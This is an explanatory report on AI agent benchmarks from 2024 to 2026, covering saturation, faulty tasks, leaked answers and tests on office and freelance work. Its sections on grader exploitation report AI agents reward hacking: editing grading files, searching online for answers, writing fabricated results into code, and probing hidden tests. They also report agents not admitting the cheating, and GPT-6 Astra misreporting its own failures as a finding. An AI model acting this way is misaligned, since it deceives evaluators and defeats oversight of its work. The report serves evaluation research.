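The first version of Terminal-Bench, released in May 2025, had 80 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each task comes with its own simulated computer, a human-checked solution, and tests. In one task, an agent had to fit two peaks in a light spectrum, but the file used different units than the agent expected. The agent looked for the peaks in the wrong places, got impossible results such as negative heights, and accepted them after what it described as a sanity check. By June, the best agent completed 52% of the tasks.

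Terminal-Bench 2.0 replaced the original version in November 2025. Its builders chose 89 tasks and dropped easier ones to keep leading models below 50%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. The models exceeded 50% from the start, and *Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports scores of up to almost 65%. In March 2026, an agent running on GPT-5.4 reached 81.8%, according to Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2*. Some leaderboard scores may have been too high, because the maintainers found cheating, including agents that found solutions online.

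People and language models had reviewed the 89 tasks before release, and testers had tried to cheat on them, but *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still found problems in 28. In 57% of these 28 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected Spark SQL. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. Some tasks had both problems.

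The repaired version, 2.1, appeared in May 2026. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, and most scored higher on 2.1, by up to 12 points. The faulty tasks had therefore lowered scores, but they had hardly affected the agents' ranking.

Time limits distorted the scores more. Over half of the failed runs on version 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus 2, a simple and slower one, but most of the gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long.

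The repaired suite, Terminal-Bench 2.1, was nearly saturated from the month it came out, when GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives OpenAI's June figure for GPT-5.6 Sol as 88.8%, or 91.9% when the model could delegate work to other agents. Vals AI's own tests, reported in *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, put GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 highest at 87.6%.

Terminal-Bench 3.0, from the summer of 2026, has 74 harder tasks. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. The new version also separated models better, with Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 growing from 4.9 to 12.7 points.

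Terminal-Bench's maintainers soon released version 4.0, which fixed 19 tasks, removed eight and allowed eight hours for every task. By late November, the best scores were 42.7% on version 3.0 and 64.8% on version 4.0, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. The difference does not measure progress, because the scores come from different models and the tasks and time limits also changed. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether testers must rerun an agent after an update, only regrade its old runs, or do neither.

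### τ-bench and its successors

τ-bench, the customer-service suite from June 2024, also outgrew its first set of tasks. GPT-4o had completed 35% of the original airline tasks. By March 2026, agents that reason before replying completed about 85% of the conversations in the newest version, τ³-bench, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* (2026), an announcement from the company that develops the suite.

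Part of the difference comes from repairs to the tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that τ³-bench had substantially changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks in its predecessor, τ²-bench. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost in total. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but failed because the grader checked for "1628". *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), however, found no major faults in τ²-bench's 114 telecom tasks.

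An average of 85% is also less impressive on a suite designed to measure repeated success. An agent with an 85% chance of passing each task would pass only 52% of them four times in a row, though that figure would be higher if the same average came from a mix of easy and hard tasks.

τ³-bench added a simulated bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the banking tasks, and still only 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed, so searching was not its only difficulty. Another addition tests spoken conversations, with accents, background noise and interruptions. Voice agents completed 26% to 38% of the tasks under these conditions.

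Sierra's later *Hyper-𝜏-bench* tests whether an agent can build a customer-service agent from a company's records and a simulated client's answers. The best agent working alone built systems that passed 23.9% of the tests, compared with 82.2% when an engineer who knew the business helped. The agents asked the client at most four questions in tasks where only the client knew 20 to 25 of the requirements.

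### MirrorCode

In June 2026, Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its code. The agent can read the documentation, run the original program and compare outputs, but it has no internet access. To pass, its version must match the original's output exactly on all tests, about a third of which are hidden.

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI considers nearly perfect but which counts as a failure under the suite's strict rule.

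The leaderboard uses 15 medium and large programs, which agents must rebuild in two programming languages. Each attempt is limited to seven days and 10 billion tokens. Opus 4.7 led the first ranking with 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed the most complex tasks.

The original programs are mostly open source, so models have probably seen their code. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed to rebuild others they seemed to remember. Memorisation may have helped, but it probably does not explain most of the results.

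### GAIA

GAIA took longer to saturate than most benchmarks. GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% in November 2023, and OpenAI's Deep Research reached 67% in February 2025. By June 2026, the best score on the official GAIA leaderboard was 93.4%, from a system that combines four models. The human baseline is 92%. The test has 300 hidden questions, so the system's 1.4-point lead over the human baseline could easily be due to chance.

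GAIA's maintainers have closed the leaderboard for its public questions because it was "no longer informative". Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark*, which lists results from Kapoor and colleagues' controlled runs, still shows a best result of about 65%, partly because it includes no model newer than GPT-5.

### How long the suites lasted

The table shows how many months after each suite's release an agent passed the human baseline on GAIA or 80% on the others. The dates for the first three suites are the latest possible, so the true times may be shorter.

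| Suite | Released | First best score | Passed 80% or human baseline | Months | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | November 2023 | 15% | By June 2026 | 31 or fewer | 93.4% (June 2026) |
| τ-bench | June 2024 | 35% (airline) | By March 2026 | 21 or fewer | About 85% (τ³-bench, March 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | By February 2026 | 18 or fewer | 95.5% (2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 1 | May 2025 | 52% (June 2025) | Replaced after 6 months | – | – |
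| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% | About May 2026 | 8 | 93.0% (November 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | November 2025 | Almost 65% | March 2026 | 4 | 82.0% (April 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | May 2026 | 83.4% | At release | 0 | 88.8% (June 2026) |
| MirrorCode | June 2026 | 56% | Not yet | – | 56% (June 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Summer 2026 | 34.4% | Not yet | – | 42.7% (November 2026) |

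The time benchmarks take to saturate has shrunk from well over a year to a few months, but the table exaggerates the trend. Agents already scored high on the last two Terminal-Bench versions to pass 80% when those versions were released. A suite released in 2026 also cannot yet have lasted two years, so the only recent suites with a known time to saturation are those that saturated quickly. Agents took about 20 months to reach the human baseline on the desktop suite OSWorld, and they were only about level with people on WebArena after nearly three years.

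SWE-bench Pro is better evidence that benchmarks are saturating faster, because its first scores were lower than those on SWE-bench Verified. Its best score rose 57 points in eight months, or about 7 points a month, compared with at least 2.6 points a month on SWE-bench Verified between that benchmark's release and February 2026. The rise on SWE-bench Pro was still 5.5 points a month when counted from GPT-5's score of 36.3%, which was obtained with looser limits.

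### Real progress or training for the test

The turnover in benchmarks could mean that agents are improving, or that developers train their models for whichever benchmark is popular. A new benchmark's first scores help distinguish these explanations, because developers have not had time to train for it. In the first SWE-bench Pro results, GPT-4o scored 4.9% and GPT-5 scored 23.3%. GPT-5 may have trained on similar tasks, but it clearly had skills that GPT-4o lacked.

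Those two models came out 15 months apart, and their scores differed by 18 points. After Scale AI published the suite, the best score rose three times as much in about half the time. One would expect this faster rise if developers began training for the suite, but scores often rise fastest in the middle of the range, and looser run limits also helped.

Low scores on a new benchmark are limited evidence that models were trained for the old one, because benchmark builders look for tasks that current models fail. Fable 5's 50-point drop between Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0 mostly reflects this choice of tasks. Models' memorisation of fixes in SWE-bench Verified is much stronger evidence that scores can rise without a matching gain in ability. Agents improved considerably between 2024 and 2026, but early scores on a new benchmark are a better guide to how they handle unfamiliar work than late scores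 on an old one.

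## Faulty tasks, leaked answers and agents that exploit the grader

An agent's score can be too high because the grader accepts bad work, because the agent has seen the answers, or because it had a larger budget than the agents it is compared with. It can also be too low, usually because a task is broken or the grader rejects good work. Researchers have measured all these errors, and some are larger than the gaps between leading models. In June 2026, METR could not give a time horizon it trusted for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model exploited the graders so often.

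### Cost and held-out tests

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues warned early about unequal budgets. They reran three complex agents on HumanEval, a suite of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with example tests, so an agent can check and revise its code before submitting it. The three agents used failed tests to debug their code, reflect on their mistakes or explore alternatives.

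A much simpler agent asked the model for new code up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, and stopped when the example tests passed. It was about as accurate as the best complex agent. Two of the complex agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than the simple agent, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times as much. On this suite, a few extra attempts worked as well as the planning and reflection that many researchers had credited for such agents' high scores. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection helps on harder problems, such as those in SWE-bench.

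Held-out tests use tasks that developers cannot see while they build an agent. Of the 17 agent suites examined in the same paper, only five had a suitable held-out test or a plan for one. Seven had none and no indication that one was planned.

STeP, then the top agent on WebArena with 35.8%, shows what can happen without such a test. Its developers wrote routines for the suite's own websites. To open a user's profile on the forum, for example, STeP added a fixed ending to the web address, a method that would fail if the site changed its addresses. This design was sensible for the developers' aim of handling a known set of tasks, but the score is a poor guide to how STeP would do on other websites.

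### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from problems like these. People who build or use task suites can use it to check whether an agent needs the intended skill to complete a task, whether the grader passes completed tasks and fails the rest, and whether the builders report the suite's weaknesses and margins of error.

They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table shows how large some of the errors were. KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics chips, and CVE-Bench tests whether they can attack websites by exploiting known weaknesses.

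| Suite | Flaw | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can change the files that grade them | An agent can score 100% without doing any job |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Agents can pass some tasks by doing nothing and others by copying out the database | Up to 40 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
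| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Changes to websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures show how much an agent could gain by using the flaw in each benchmark, so published scores were not necessarily wrong by that much. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from checking the work of real agents.

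Flaws in a few tasks can also change a ranking. Weak tests affected only 5.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified but made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect, according to Zhu and colleagues.

The researchers found a second flaw in CVE-Bench through trial runs. Agents succeeded suspiciously often at one kind of attack because they could reach a server directly, when they were supposed to make the website contact it. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

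### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Scores are not comparable if every developer uses a different scaffold and budget, and a checklist that finds flaws in a suite cannot fix that. For their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine suites with the same software, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Before then, only two of the nine suites had been run with the same scaffold for at least four of these models.

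The scaffold made a large difference to scores. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, models did better with a scaffold built for software repair than with a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the Browser Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so using either scaffold for every model would have favoured one company.

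Cost also limited the comparison. The researchers did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online-Mind2Web, because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000.

They then used a language model to search the logs of 1,634 runs on three suites for shortcuts and other problems, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a suite of web research tasks, they found that an agent had looked up the suite's stored answer online. On two science suites, some agents had written made-up but plausible results into their code to pass the tests.

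The logs also showed why some scores were too low. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though it might have failed anyway. AssistantBench's instructions tell agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information, because it was unsure it had enough.

### How often agents exploit the grader

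METR counts a run as cheating if the agent raises its score by using a bug in the test or a method that the task forbids. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 eventually did this in every run of one RE-Bench task. o3 exploited the grader more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, METR's larger set of software tasks. This may be because agents could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, but the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different scaffolds for the two sets of tasks.

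In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute searched for the same behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested sometimes tried to break the rules. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task, and probing the test software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

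| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs per model, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. The true rates may be higher because the language model that searched the runs can miss cases.

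### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1, its set of 228 tasks. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, the agent extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts the runs in which it cheated.

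| Treatment of runs with exploits | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, because the agent might have completed some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data on several informative long tasks, and may make the horizon too long if the agent mostly cheated on tasks it could not otherwise do. The longest figure counts finding an answer as doing the work.

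The figures are so far apart because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The next table uses METR's formula to show the success rates each horizon would imply. It assumes a slope of 0.6, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, because METR did not give one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

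| Task length | 11.3-hour horizon | 71-hour horizon | 270-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% | 93% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 55% | 79% | 89% |
| 16 hours | 45% | 71% | 84% |
| 30 hours | 36% | 63% | 79% |

From the first column to the last, the horizon grows 24-fold, but the success rate on 16-hour tasks less than doubles. With six runs per task, METR has only 30 runs on the five longest tasks. At the 16-hour success rates, an agent with the shortest horizon would pass about 13 of these runs, and an agent with the longest would pass about 25. Changing the verdict on a dozen long runs and some shorter ones can therefore move the horizon from half a day to several working weeks.

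A 270-hour horizon is also nine times as long as METR's longest task, so that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because the judgment partly assumes that trend, it cannot be used as evidence for the trend. OpenAI had to approve the published evaluation, but METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

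GPT-5.4 had the same problem to a lesser degree in the spring. Its time horizon was about 5.7 hours when exploits counted as failures and about 13 hours when they were allowed, according to an AI-generated news report by Smith. The difference is 1.2 doublings, compared with 4.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What testers do about it

METR's main defence is to read the logs and change the scores. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review these runs and decide how to score them. This work is part of the reason a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. AISI also has people review the transcripts for every capability result it publishes.

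Testers cannot rely on an agent to tell them whether it cheated. In AISI's tests, models did not reliably admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted the forbidden action, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Different instructions may help, but the evidence is limited. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* found that o3 exploited the grader in all ten runs of one task, and that clarifying the instructions made no difference. An instruction that gave the model more of a situation to respond to reduced the number to three out of ten. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, but it comes from one model and one task.

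Private tasks guard against leaked answers, but an agent can still exploit a flaw it discovers during a run. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues advise builders to make the answers and grading files completely inaccessible to the agent.

### Whether errors could explain the upward trend

Flaws could produce an upward trend only if they raised newer agents' scores more than older ones'. This is possible because newer models train on more of the public answers and may be better at finding flaws. The memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified probably raised later scores more than earlier ones.

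For time horizons, the effect seems too small to explain most of the rise. METR already counts the exploits it detects as failures, so only the undetected ones can lengthen its published horizons. Suppose METR had missed exploits in 14% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs on 12-hour tasks, which is as high as the highest rate of attempts in AISI's tests:

- The model's true success rate on these tasks would be 36% instead of 50%.
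- With a slope of 0.6, its 50% horizon would be about 4.6 hours instead of 12.
- The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes would be 6.1 doublings instead of 7.5, or one every 5.7 months instead of every 4.7.

Growth would be slower but still fast. The real error could be larger if undetected exploits were concentrated in the longest tasks, as o3's detected exploits were concentrated in RE-Bench. But when METR left out all its public tasks, including RE-Bench, Opus 4.6 still had a time horizon of about seven hours.

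Some errors also made horizons too short. According to a comment on tdko's posts about METR's results, GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes might have been 161 minutes without failures the model didn't cause.

The uncertainty is much greater for the newest models. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol, two months later, appears to be behind it if exploits count as failures and far ahead if they count as successes. Grader exploitation therefore cannot explain the rise from minutes to hours, but it can make progress since the spring of 2026 look either stalled or very rapid.

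## Tests on office work and paid projects

Most of the tests described so far use software tasks that a program can grade. Since late 2024, researchers have also tested agents on office work and freelance projects, mostly with human judges, and some of these scores are far lower. Claude Fable 5 had reached 95% on SWE-bench Verified by June 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, it matched paid freelancers on only about 16% of their projects.

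| Test | Source of tasks | Grader | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Tasks written for a simulated software company | A program that checks several points in each task | 30% |
| GDPval | Tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work | Professionals, who compare the agent's work with an expert's | 47.6% (autumn 2025), 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly freelancers | Trained evaluators, who compare the agent's work with the professional's | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (July 2026) |
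| Epoch AI's test | Regular work at Epoch AI | Epoch AI, by its standards for employees | 65% of requirements (October 2026) |

### TheAgentCompany

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company. Agents browse its internal websites, write code, run programs and message colleagues played by language models. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which describes a later benchmark built on the same environment, lists four services that the agents use: GitLab for code, Plane for project management, RocketChat for messages and ownCloud for shared files. The grader gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

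The best agent completed 30% of the tasks without help, mostly the simpler ones. Xu and colleagues concluded that the agents could not yet do longer, harder tasks.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of jobs. It includes the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, within each sector, the occupations with the highest total earnings that consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks.

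*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one of these tasks. An account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The agent receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and delivers an Excel file.

OpenAI scored models on 220 of the tasks. People from the relevant occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and an expert, spending over an hour per comparison on average. They could sometimes guess which work was the model's, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

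Work that lost a comparison was often still usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and roughly half as acceptable but weaker than the expert's work. In the other 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying GPT-5 first. An average task took an expert 404 minutes, while GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast and needed 4 or 5 minutes. But checking its work took another 109 minutes, and with a win rate of 39%, the expert would have to redo 61% of the tasks:

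4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The saving is therefore only about 11%. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the same procedure would take longer than doing the work without AI. The estimate understates the saving by assuming that the expert starts again even when the model's work is acceptable, but it also leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes, which would reduce the saving.

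### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI published *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the test mostly from past work they bought from freelancers on the website Upwork, along with the clients' instructions and files. The projects include 3D models, building plans, videos, music and games. The average project took a freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

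One project requires five short 3D animations to advertise a set of earbuds, plus the 3D models themselves. The client supplies pictures of the earbuds and their charging case. Brand and Burnham say the project reportedly took 60 hours of human work. GPT-5 attempted it and failed.

Three evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The best agent, a commercial product called Manus, met this standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were mostly cheap projects, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991 (1.2%).

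Evaluators said that 45.6% of the agents' deliverables were poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their reliability because almost everything failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would also agree 94% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03). In a more informative check, two of the researchers regraded 50 random cases and found no good work that the evaluators had failed. Because the sample was small, they estimated that the true rate of such errors could be as high as 5.8%. Even if 5.8% of all the failed projects should have passed, Manus would have scored only about 8%.

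### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other

Both tests included GPT-5 in autumn 2025, so the gap in their results is not due to different models. The tests differ in what counts as success, how long the work takes, what kind of files it involves and how the agents were set up.

The tests' different rules for success probably explain little of the gap between their scores. On GDPval, an agent only has to match one expert's work, which may be weak. The Remote Labor Index also requires work that a client would accept. But on GDPval, acceptable work can still lose if the expert's is better. If GDPval had counted all the work that the second group of experts found acceptable, GPT-5 would have scored roughly 80%, and the gap would be even wider.

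Project length may explain some of the gap. GDPval tasks take an average of about 7 hours, a quarter as long as the freelance projects, and models won less often on the longer tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found in 2026 that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so it could not fit a time horizon to the results. For example, transcribing music was still too hard for the agents, though a skilled person can do it quickly, and they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

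Agents can also score low on short tasks. Tasks in APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work, take about two hours, and the best score in February 2026 was 30%. But its builders deliberately made the tasks harder for models, so the score does not isolate the effect of task length.

The difference in the kind of work is a more convincing explanation. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the result is a text or an Office file. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing from the Remote Labor Index because AI could already do many such projects. Most of the remaining projects were visual or audio work. The agents' few successes included sound editing, logos, a written report and code for interactive charts, which require little checking of complex visuals.

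GPT-5 had trouble with visual work on GDPval too. It made egregious formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files. Patwardhan and colleagues then told it to convert its pages to images and inspect them before submitting. These instructions reduced the figure to 64% and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

The first Remote Labor Index scores were probably also too low because of the set-up. According to Brand and Burnham, agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the testers provided more time and software.

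Both tests give the agent complete instructions and accept a single submission, but real clients and managers often leave out details and ask for changes. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people will delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time checking the results, not that AI can take over whole jobs.

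### Scores in 2026

By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had matched or beaten experts in 74% of GDPval comparisons. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, later tested five newer models on GDPval's public tasks and on its own extended version of the test. The models scored 79% to 86% on the public tasks but 58% to 65% on the extended version. Claude Fable 5 scored lowest on the public tasks and highest on the extended version.

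Some developers may have trained their models on the public tasks or similar ones, or Mercor's tasks may be harder. The change in ranking suggests that the public scores no longer separate leading models well.

On the Remote Labor Index, the best score was still 4.2% early in the year, from Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the Center for AI Safety reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, the figure first published.)

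The testers had also changed the set-up, giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, when needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. Part of the rise since Opus 4.6 may therefore come from the scaffold. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better evidence of a stronger model, since both ran in the same scaffold. Fable 5 had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, but mainly because it costs more per token.

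The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as people did. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what such a judge can miss. A client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the model in the right program to notice the flaws, and current agents are not good at using such programs.

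### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to have agents do his job, and they failed every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes repeating such trials regularly to supplement benchmarks.

A larger test followed in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help. Epoch AI graded the results itself against a list of requirements it would apply to an employee's work.

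Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean that 65% of the work can be automated. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every submission if a person had made it.

The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a chart with far too much information.

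In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including the new Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short of the standard for employees. Those two led Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI had advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

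Epoch AI's results come from a small number of tasks at one research organisation, so they are weak evidence about office work in general. The test also leaves out some work AI can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

### How fast the scores rose

The table compares these tests with two software suites, using the gain in percentage points per month.

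| Test | Scores compared | Period | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% to 80.9% | August 2024 to February 2026 | At least 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% to 80.3% | September 2025 to May 2026 | About 7 |
| GDPval, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 12.5% to 39.0% | May 2024 to August 2025 | 1.8 |
| GDPval, best model | 47.6% to 74% | Autumn 2025 to February 2026 | About 6 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 15.8% | October 2025 to July 2026 | 1.5 |

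Scores on GDPval rose about as fast as scores on software tests. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the score rose by 26 points on GDPval and 18 on SWE-bench Pro. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the GDPval scores of OpenAI's models rose roughly in a straight line. The faster rise after autumn 2025 is based on only two scores, from models made by different companies, so it does not show that progress sped up.

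Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose more slowly, but they started near zero, where progress is usually slow. The original SWE-bench is a fairer comparison because its scores also started low. They rose from 2% in October 2023 to 16% for GPT-4o with Agentless by August 2024. That took about ten months, while a similar rise on the Remote Labor Index took nine. Better scaffolds contributed to both increases.

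The Remote Labor Index has too few comparable scores to fit a trend. Its best score rose from 2.5% to 4.2% to 15.8% while the set-up changed, and those scores could be consistent with either a steady acceleration or a single jump. TheAgentCompany's 30% is a single result, and Epoch AI's October and November tests were only a month apart.

GDPx, a set of 206 difficult professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is too new to show how capability changed since 2023. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report that its best score rose from 12% to 19.3% within its first month. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, law and biology, and think it is a mistake to choose them by share of the economy, as GDPval does. Safety filters blocked some models from attempting certain tasks, so part of any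 future rise in scores could come from looser filters.

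## Passing tests compared with producing usable work

Higher scores could mean that agents need less help with real work, or mainly that they are better at tasks a program can check. OpenAI takes the first view of its own agents. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the writer Ramez Naam argued that agents inside OpenAI and Google did far worse on real research than benchmark trends predict.

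Each view is partly right. Agents produce much less usable work than their scores suggest, but the amount has been growing quickly.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

In August 2025, METR compared automatic tests with full human review on tasks from large open-source projects. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote code that did what the task asked but was not ready to use because it had too few tests, lacked documentation or did not meet the project's coding standards.

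METR followed this up in March 2026 with a note, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, reviewed patches that had passed the hidden tests and would have rejected about half of them. At that rate, an agent that scores 70% writes an acceptable patch for about 35% of the problems.

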